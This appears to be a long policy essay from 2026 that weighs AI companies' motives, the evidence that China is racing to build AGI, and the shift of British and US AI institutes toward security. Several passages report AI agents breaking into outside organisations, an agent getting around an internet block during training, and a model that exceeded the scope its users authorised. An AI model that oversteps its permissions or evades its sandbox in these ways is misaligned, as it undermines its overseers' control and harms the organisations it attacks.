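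Musk's lawyer suggested that Altman had a "fixation" with being chief executive and questioned him in court about the 2017 email on his motives, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. Helen Toner, a member of the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, testified to a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Fortune (2026) reported that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board in 2023 that described a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever said he later backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed.

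Sutskever's memo deserves more weight than most of the testimony because he wrote it before the lawsuit, so he was not trying to influence the outcome. It concerns how Altman treated colleagues, though, and Altman could have misled them and still feared AI. Someone who accepts the memo has reason to doubt Altman's word, and should therefore rely less on what he says about AI's dangers or about China, and more on what OpenAI does.

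The court never ruled on anyone's motives. On 18 May the jury found, after about two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The case then headed to appeal with its central claims untested, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight Heads to Appeal With Core Claims Untested*.

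### The pitch to intelligence officials

Altman's 2017 conversation with American intelligence officials is more direct evidence that he invoked China strategically. According to Transformer, The New Yorker reported that he told them China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

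Altman made a specific factual claim about China and used it to ask for money, in the same year that OpenAI worked out it needed billions. That reveals more than merely mentioning China would. The plan China had published that July was not such a project. The article Musk forwarded described a national effort to lead in AI for use in farming, manufacturing, security and surveillance.

If Altman had no other source, he was at best careless with an alarming claim that would bring him funding. If someone told him about a secret programme, he may have believed it and been wrong. The official's conclusion is one unnamed person's judgement and doesn't settle which of these happened. Still, this episode is stronger evidence for the motive claim than all of OpenAI's later policy submissions, because a strategic speaker is much more likely than a careful believer to assert a foreign crash programme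 without good evidence.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund suggests that he believes his forecast of a huge build-out. It is not evidence of whether he is sincere about China racing or about controlling AGI, because the fund gains from the build-out either way. The fund gives him a reason to oppose a pause, since a pause would hurt the companies he invests in, but he had already rejected one in his essay before the fund existed.

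### The end of the bans on military use

Several companies that used to refuse military work no longer do. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" applications until January 2024. Meta's licence for its Llama models also ruled out military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025, saying that democracies should lead in AI.

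The reversals don't help much in determining whether a company's leaders were sincere or opportunistic. A company that only wanted revenue would have made them once the Pentagon had money to spend, and so would one whose leaders had come to believe in something like Amodei's entente strategy, which depends on democratic armies having the best AI. The reversals are better evidence about voluntary restrictions, which companies kept while military customers were few and abandoned when there was business to gain.

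### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had no such ban, and the Defense Department began using its Claude models in March 2025 under a special usage policy for government. In September 2025 the department insisted on having Claude for "all lawful uses". In a later court petition, Anthropic said it had given up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

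Neither side gave way. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and on 4 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. Contractors could no longer use Anthropic's technology in their work for the Defense Department, which also began removing Claude from its own systems.

The direct loss was small, since the $200 million agreement Amodei had mentioned in October 2025 was less than 3 percent of a year's revenue at the rate he gave then. The label threatened much more revenue, because many of Anthropic's customers also supply the military and might have preferred a vendor that caused them no trouble. Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026) also raised the danger that the government would take over an AI company or force one to deliver what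 it wanted.

Anthropic could have had selfish reasons to refuse. Its staff and customers may like a company that stands up to the Pentagon, and the backlash against OpenAI for making a deal suggests that the public does. It might also have wanted to avoid responsibility for a weapon that kills the wrong people. These reasons justify putting the chance that a strategic company would refuse above the 10 percent in the example. But a strategic company would more probably have looked for wording that kept the contract, particularly after making so many other concessions.

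OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department at the height of the quarrel. Altman said he was trying to calm the conflict between the military and the industry, and he opposed the label on Anthropic. He also admitted in a memo that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as Fortune (2026) reported, and said new language would bar "intentionally" using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.

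The word "intentionally" could leave room for surveillance that sweeps up Americans while the government is looking for someone else. The Intercept (2026) objected that nobody outside could check the limits, because neither OpenAI nor the government would publish the contract and OpenAI had released only snippets. An executive would have made this deal whether the aim was to protect the industry or to take a competitor's customer. Publishing the terms would help show which motive was at work, since only an executive who had accepted weak limits would have much reason to fear publication.

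The two limits Anthropic kept match what Amodei said about domestic surveillance and drone armies in *The Adolescence of Technology*. But he published the essay in January 2026, during the negotiations, which makes the match weaker evidence of his motives. The refusal is also only indirect evidence of whether he fears losing control of AI. It shows that Anthropic will accept a loss to restrict what people do with its models, which a company could do without believing that AI might kill everyone.

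### What the judges made of motive

Two courts reached different results. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, and struck down the designation under one of the two laws. She wrote that the government's actions came from a "desire to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" in criticising the government, and that the government had no basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage its model. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the decision.

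On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, which Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it performing military functions. They said they had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

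Lin found that government officials used the language of national security to punish a critic. Her finding is stronger evidence for the motive claim than anything in the record about companies, because she reached it as a judge after hearing both sides. The appeals judges rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation in the case before them, but they had "no quarrel" with her conclusions, since a designation under the second law doesn't require a bad motive on Anthropic's part.

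The majority's worry also suggests a less flattering view of Anthropic's refusal, because a company that decides which lawful orders an army's software will carry out has power over that army, however good its reasons. Anthropic may have refused on principle and also believed that it should have the final say over how people use Claude.

The case is still open. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court, arguing that the ruling could allow a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to be used against any government contractor. On 18 November the administration asked the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear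 the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic's warnings about AI have been used against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump cited the company's statements about the threat from frontier models when urging the court to leave the ruling alone. If companies could foresee such use, a strategic one would be less likely to issue warnings. If that likelihood in the example were 0.6 instead of 0.8, a warning would raise the estimate from 0.50 to 0.60 instead of 0.53. But Anthropic issued most of its warnings before this happened, so those should raise the estimate only slightly above 0.53.

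### Holding models back

In spring 2026, Anthropic decided that its Mythos 5 model was too good at hacking for general release. It set up Project Glasswing to give people who defend computer networks controlled access to the model before attackers had anything like it (Hersman, 2026, *Before the Next Mythos Moment*).

Anthropic gave up sales by limiting access to Mythos, but the decision also had commercial advantages. Calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound like the best in the world, large customers are grateful for early access, and the limits reduced the risk that Anthropic would be blamed for the first major attack by a criminal using Mythos. A company pursuing its long-term commercial interests might well have done the same.

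Government pressure is a poorer explanation, because Anthropic restricted Mythos before officials forced it to do anything. The government did not force the company to act until 12 June, when it made Anthropic take down both Mythos and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic objected that officials were reacting to a narrow jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government.

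So Anthropic was cautious when it made the decision itself but objected when the government made it. It may have been right about the jailbreak, and Hersman, a former Pentagon official, says the government's handling seemed "punitive and arbitrary". But Anthropic's conduct also supports critics who say Amodei wants to make these decisions himself, because a cautious company that dislikes being overruled would act this way.

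Pressure from officials explains more of the caution at OpenAI. Sam Altman said in an interview that the company made "many changes" during weeks of talks with officials, including the commerce and treasury secretaries, before the wide release of GPT-5.6 in July (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026). He did not say what the changes were, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the caution was OpenAI's own.

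### The pauses and the shelved model

Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July that year, the company suspended the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release for two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, which had also found its models breaking into outside organisations during tests, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

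In September an OpenAI agent got around a block on internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The company then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses that let them operate tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It promised to resume training only once it was confident in its new safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

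Almost any company would pause after its software had broken into someone else's computers. Its lawyers would insist on it, whatever its executives believed about extinction, and a company that had annoyed the government would have another reason to pause. The August pause was also short compared with an American lead of six to nine months. A longer pause, like the one in September, sacrifices more and is therefore stronger evidence of a company's motives, but that pause followed so much bad publicity that a strategic company might have seen no alternative.

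OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October is better evidence of its motives. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of its own test results, while competitors were releasing new models every few weeks.

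Still, Sacks's points about customers and liability apply here, since a model that exceeds its instructions is a faulty product as well as a dangerous one. One might guess that a sincere company would shelve the model 70 percent of the time and a strategic one 40 percent. Shelving it would then raise an observer's probability that the company is sincere from 50 to 64 percent. A refusal like Anthropic's might raise it a good deal more.

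Fear of putting off investors with a scandal just before a share sale is a weak explanation for the September pause or for OpenAI's decision to shelve the model. Altman had said on 12 September, before the pause and the news of the shelving, that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. According to Fortune, he called it an "ill-advised moment" because of concerns about AI safety. Postponing the sale is only mild evidence of such concern, since a company whose agents had just attacked another business might have struggled to sell its shares at a good price.

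### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In February 2026, the month its dispute with the Pentagon became public, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. Earlier versions had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

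A strategic company would want to drop such a promise. It is easy to make and attracts idealistic employees, but it becomes a disadvantage once the company has to stop while a competitor moves ahead. The change came while competition was intensifying, which fits this explanation well.

A sincere company might also drop the pledge if it thought that pausing alone would only help competitors that are more reckless. Someone persuaded by this would put the chance of that nearer 0.5 than 0.3, and the estimate in the example would then fall only from 0.82 to 0.79. Dropping the pledge is weak evidence about Amodei's honesty unless one already knows what he thinks of OpenAI and China.

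The companies' conduct shows more about how far others can rely on their promises than about their motives. In late 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely. He may mean it, but his company had already removed a written promise to stop, and its remaining commitment depends on how close its competitors are. A government deciding whether to trust voluntary commitments should consider this even if it has no doubts about his character.

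In the same month, Anthropic risked its military business over two contract clauses and gave itself permission to keep up with its competitors. The two decisions are consistent if its leaders will sacrifice revenue for their principles but not their place at the frontier. OpenAI has made the same kind of sacrifice in 2026, giving up some weeks of training and a product launch.

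## Whether China is racing to build AGI

Anthropic now promises to pause only if it has a significant lead, and Amodei would let American companies slow down only by as much as they lead China. How cautious they can be therefore depends partly on what China is doing. Jacob Helberg said that China was racing towards AGI, but that claim raises separate questions about whether the Chinese government wants AGI, whether Chinese companies want it and can build it, whether China is close enough to win, and whether it would gain as much from winning as Americans fear. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that some Chinese companies want AGI, that the government has other priorities, and that the best Chinese models are roughly six to nine months behind American ones. The value of a Chinese lead is much harder to judge.

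### What Beijing's plans say

The AI+ Initiative of 2025, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through the economy, much as the Internet+ plan of 2015 did with the internet, and its most urgent goals are to boost growth and cope with demographic problems. Chan (2026) told a House committee that the initiative covers manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery, research, education and government services.

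China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026 and running to 2030, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes this cautious wording to mean that the government has not committed to any approach. The plan is far more forceful on chips, and Chan quotes its call for "extraordinary measures" to break through American-led export controls. It sets no similarly urgent goal for AGI. The plan also gives priority to "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots and other machines, which is a key target of a new $138 billion state venture-capital fund.

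Translation makes the plans harder to interpret. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, literally means "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology with many uses more than a machine that equals a person at everything. Translating it as "AGI" can make a plan for versatile software look like a plan to match the human mind. But an official who meant AGI in the American sense would use the same term, so the wording alone doesn't show which meaning is intended.

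Other official statements fit the modest reading. China's top economic planning body, writing in the state newspaper *People's Daily*, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has also made no concerted move to centralise computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for any serious large-scale, state-led attempt at AGI.

Several prominent Chinese scientists, including Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Zhu also doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI. If they are right, a government that invests heavily in robots is moving towards AGI even if it mainly wants better factories. But a race also requires the belief that arriving first matters a great deal, and people who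 compare AI with electricity don't seem to hold it, since no country gained lasting dominance by electrifying first.

### Companies that want AGI

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), a survey of expert opinion, cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had called AGI the company's primary objective. It also lists Alibaba and Meta among the established companies aiming for superintelligence. If wanting to build AGI counts as racing, Helberg's claim is true of some Chinese companies.

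The Chinese companies spend far less than their American competitors. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. When Chan testified in April 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year, an average of about $160 billion each and roughly nine times Alibaba's annual rate. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, including its stock-market flotation, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The comparison is rough, because the American data centres also serve ordinary customers and Alibaba is only one of several large Chinese companies.

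Low spending could reflect either a lack of ambition or a lack of means. Chan says Chinese companies, especially startups, are short of both chips and capital. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power and AGI wouldn't make sense for Chinese developers in that position. They have worked on efficiency instead. Many of their models activate only part of the network for each piece of text, and some store the network's numbers with less precision to run on less hardware. These methods make AI cheaper to use in a hospital or a factory, but they would also help a company trying to reach AGI with too few chips.

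Sales of Nvidia's H200 chips are a better test, because Chinese companies can buy them under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 while China tried to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such weak demand is hard to reconcile with an all-out race, because a country in a hurry to reach AGI would presumably buy every good chip it could get and worry about independence later. The evidence is not conclusive, however, because Bessent was defending his government's chip policy and some Chinese companies were renting chips abroad.

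### How far behind Chinese models are

Chan estimated that the best Chinese models were "several months or more" behind the American ones, based on tests of mathematics, reasoning, programming and long autonomous tasks. The Commerce Department put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, and Tarun Chhabra estimated a gap of six to nine months. A gap in months usually means how long ago American models performed as well as the Chinese ones do now.

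The gap looks different when measured by test scores. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines many tests into one number, and in late September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led it with 58, according to Artificial Analysis's page on the model. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of two other leading Chinese models, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. The difference of nearly 12 points is substantial, but nobody can convert it directly into a lead in months, and a high test score doesn't mean a model is close to AGI.

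All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic restricted Mythos, so the American lead may be longer than estimated. Chinese companies could be holding models back too, though many publish downloadable models and detailed technical reports.

China is ahead in one important respect if the measure is use rather than ability. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face and Alibaba's Qwen models have passed Meta's Llama in popularity. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen. One would expect this from an industry trying to spread AI widely. American companies still earn much more from their models because most of these companies charge for access.

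People who think China is racing can point to how quickly it catches up. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models match the performance of frontier models within months. Distillation explains part of this. It helps a company follow a leader but is much less useful for overtaking one, because the follower needs a better model to copy. Chan warns against attributing all of China's progress to distillation. He says Chinese developers have published innovations that American researchers recognise, and that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Chinese developers may therefore be able to go further on their own than imitators could.

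### What a Chinese lead would be worth

Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first to build superintelligence could overpower everyone else. Like Aschenbrenner's argument, it relies on AI taking over AI research, so that a small lead keeps growing. They contrast this with a "replacement doctrine", in which AI does much of the work that people do now but doesn't let one country prevail over all others. The Chinese plans fit the replacement doctrine much better.

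A lead in AI is not necessarily self-reinforcing. Suppose AI capability doubles every six months and China is six months ahead. American models are half as capable as Chinese ones. If AI takes over the research in both countries and capability doubles every month, a six-month lead makes the Chinese models 64 times as capable (2⁶). But the United States is still only six months behind, and it will match China's current models in six months unless China stops it. For the lead to last, China would have to attack, sabotage or coerce the United States during those months, or improve its AI faster than the United States could at the same stage.

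China is poorly placed to speed up AI progress by automating research, because running many copies of an AI researcher would take enormous amounts of computing power. A Chinese company that found a better method than its American competitors would have fewer chips to run it on. Chan told the committee that if everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI, the United States would have the decisive advantage. China would be better placed to turn new designs into drones and robots, because it has deep supply chains for making them. The Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

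Some critics reject the idea that either country could gain a decisive lead. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, says in its subtitle that neither can achieve "true tech dominance". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also attacks the race narrative, in his paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, but he doesn't rule out such a lead. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely and turn it into a lasting global one. He thinks this depends on several assumptions, including that AI can speed up AI research and that the leader can hold or extend its lead after a certain point.

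### A secret race, or a later one

China could be hiding an AGI programme, as Michael Kuiken feared when he told his fellow commissioners not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. By itself, this is weak evidence that no programme exists, since a well-hidden one would leave few signs, and the Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme after signing the treaty banning such weapons. But an AGI programme would be harder to hide than a germ laboratory, because it would need vast data centres, a large share of China's scarcest chips, and leading researchers whose colleagues would notice if they stopped publishing.

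Americans have also wrongly believed that rivals were racing them to build weapons. Germany decided against a crash programme for the atomic bomb in 1942, and the Soviet Union decided against a large build-up of long-range missiles in 1958, while the United States rushed to stay ahead of both. The possibility of a secret programme is a good reason to look for one, but not enough to assume that it exists.

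Few people doubt that China wants AI for its armed forces. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. This is a legitimate concern for American defence planners, but an army doesn't need AGI to pick targets or coordinate drones.

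The possibility that Beijing will change its mind is more serious. Officials who now compare AI with electricity might think differently after watching American systems do research or break into foreign networks. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The government has also shown that it can mobilise an industry, through a chip effort that Chan describes as "Manhattan Project-like". Chinese factories aim to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within a year or two. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine, though practical use is probably years away. China could later use these chips to build AGI, whatever its reasons for making them. Evidence that it wasn't racing in 2026 is therefore only a rough guide to what it will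 do in 2029.

### How American policy could start a race

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. His conclusion about China depends on evidence from its plans, spending and behaviour, because who spread the story doesn't determine whether it is true. Several accounts of that evidence rely on one another. Transformer's article quotes Chan and draws on a paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Their agreement should count for less than agreement among independent accounts.

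Chan also warns that the story could become self-fulfilling, and the history of chips shows how this might happen. China had planned since 2014 to become a world leader in the industry, but Chan says American restrictions intensified the effort. The first Trump administration cut the technology company Huawei off from its Taiwanese chipmaker, and the Biden administration then imposed wider controls. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese-made chips had 41 percent. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term. He would keep them but use them selectively.

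Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which Washington takes harsher measures to stay ahead and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. Talk of a race can have a similar effect. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published an action plan that opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. She told Transformer that one Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Harding, Turobov and colleagues (2026) also challenge the race metaphor in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a Cambridge anthology. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, they think the metaphor is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become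 self-fulfilling.

The self-fulfilling prophecy of a race has so far come true for chips but not for AGI. Americans have talked about an AI race since 2017, and the U.S.-China Commission publicly proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024. Sixteen months later, China's new Five-Year Plan promised only to "explore" AGI. Either Beijing doesn't believe the American talk, or it doesn't think AGI is close or important enough to justify a crash programme. Chip restrictions directly harm Chinese companies, so it makes sense that they provoked a stronger response than speeches did. An American government project to build AGI might also provoke a stronger response.

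### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The September meeting produced a channel for AI incidents and regular talks that the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the talks cover both the risks and the benefits of the technology, and the next exchange was due by November. The channel could help one government explain that nobody had ordered an attack if an AI agent from its country broke into the other's networks, but it doesn't limit what either country may build.

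Meeting Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but neither side announced a major breakthrough.

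The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. It is also unclear which operations count as major, or whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds counts as taking part.

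A government could keep this promise and still race to AGI, because the promise covers the use of AI in war, not its development. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American companies needed to keep their lead. Three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The two governments are competing over chips, whether or not both are racing to build AGI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

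### Findings that would confirm a race

Much of the existing evidence fits both a race to AGI and a general drive to modernise, so it helps to decide in advance which findings would change one's mind. Each such finding would make it more likely that China is racing, but would also have a more ordinary explanation.

| Finding | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|
| The state gathers scarce AI chips into a few data centres under its own direction | It wants a national computing service for universities and industry |
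| Leading companies stop releasing models, and their researchers stop publishing | They want to charge for their models, as American companies do |
| An official plan sets AGI as a goal, with a budget and a deadline | "General-purpose" AI means versatile AI for industry |
| Companies buy every advanced foreign chip they can, despite the push for independence | Their customers want more computing power |
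| Spending on AI rises to American levels | Demand for AI services grows, or capital becomes easier to raise |

The strongest sign of a race would be the government centralising computing power, especially if it took chips from paying customers and gave them to one or two projects training ever-larger models. A state that mainly wants AI in hospitals and factories has little reason to do that. If the leading researchers also stopped publishing, a race would be hard to doubt. But a Chinese crash programme discovered in 2028 would not show that Helberg was right in 2024, since American policy might have provoked it in the meantime.

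## Which risks governments attend to once AI is a security matter

American and British officials have reorganised government testing of AI around security. Both countries created AI safety institutes around the end of 2023 and removed "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. Each government also changed the risks it listed in its published statements of the institute's purpose. Britain dropped bias, and the United States dropped risks to individual rights. Loss of control remained part of the British institute's work, and it returned to American policy mainly as a problem for the armed forces.

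### The British institute's new name

Rishi Sunak's government gave the AI Safety Institute a wide remit in November 2023. The launch announcement, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised tests for everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. A policy paper of the same month, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set four priorities for the tests:

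- abilities that criminals or terrorists could use, such as help with cyberattacks, disinformation, or chemical and biological weapons;
- effects on society, including discrimination, loss of privacy, manipulation and damage to democracy;
- how easily people can break a model's safeguards or steal the model;
- loss of control, including whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

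Security was therefore part of the institute's work from the start. The policy paper gave it as a reason for a public institute, since some tests require secret knowledge that only governments hold.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, and said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's scientists.

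In the same release Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". That is wrong as a description of its stated priorities, because one of the four it set in 2023 included discrimination and biased outputs. It could be right in practice if the institute had done little work on them. Ian Hogarth, its chair, hinted at this when he said the focus had been on security from the start.

Kyle (2025) explained himself ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI. So the government moved the subject elsewhere rather than abandoning it. But the institute's special job was to test the most advanced models, sometimes before their release, and a programme that encourages fairer software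 is a poor substitute for that testing.

The press release did not mention loss of control, but the letter did. Citing an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. A ministerial statement of the same day, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, called the institute "critical" to dealing with this. The institute's research also continued to cover the subject, since Rendall and colleagues cite its work among their evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page describes a mission broad enough to cover almost any AI risk, which is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

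Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, criticised the new name because he was concerned that the AI Security Institute would stop studying some risks. He said the government seemed to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) raised the concern that the AI Security Institute might help to deploy commercial AI models, which armed forces were starting to use. The AI Now Institute thought the models' weaknesses to cyberattack made them a threat to national security themselves.

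### The American centre

In May 2024 Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, published a strategy for the US AI Safety Institute. The strategy covered risks to "national security, public safety, and individual rights", according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). The US Department of Commerce announced that she also planned a worldwide network of such institutes.

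Her successor, Howard Lutnick, replaced the institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also looks for back doors and hidden foreign influence in adversaries' models and assesses the state of international AI competition. Raimondo had wanted a network of foreign partners, while Lutnick wanted the centre to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

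Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He may have been thinking of Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry for national defence, to make companies report their safety tests. He was accusing officials of using national security to impose regulation, whereas the usual charge, which the AI Now Institute makes, is that companies use it to escape regulation. But he kept national security as a standard. In the same statement he promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards", and almost everything the centre tests for is a national-security risk.

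| Risk | Britain, 2023 to 2025 | United States, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Kept, with closer links to security agencies | Kept, and named as a priority |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Kept | Kept, and named as a priority |
| Foreign models | Gained: Kyle ordered tests of models "wherever they come from" | Gained: back doors, foreign influence and rivals' progress |
| Fraud and child abuse images | Gained: a new team with the Home Office | Not mentioned |
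| Bias and discrimination | Dropped, and left to other programmes | Dropped along with "individual rights" |
| Privacy, manipulation, effects on democracy | Weakened: the announcement mentions only deliberate attacks on democracy | Dropped, apart from foreign influence |
| Loss of control | Kept, though missing from the announcement | Not among the listed tasks |

As the effect claim predicts, nearly every risk that officials kept or added involves a culprit, such as a hacker, a terrorist, a fraudster or a foreign government. There is no such culprit when a hiring program rejects women or a model escapes its makers' control.

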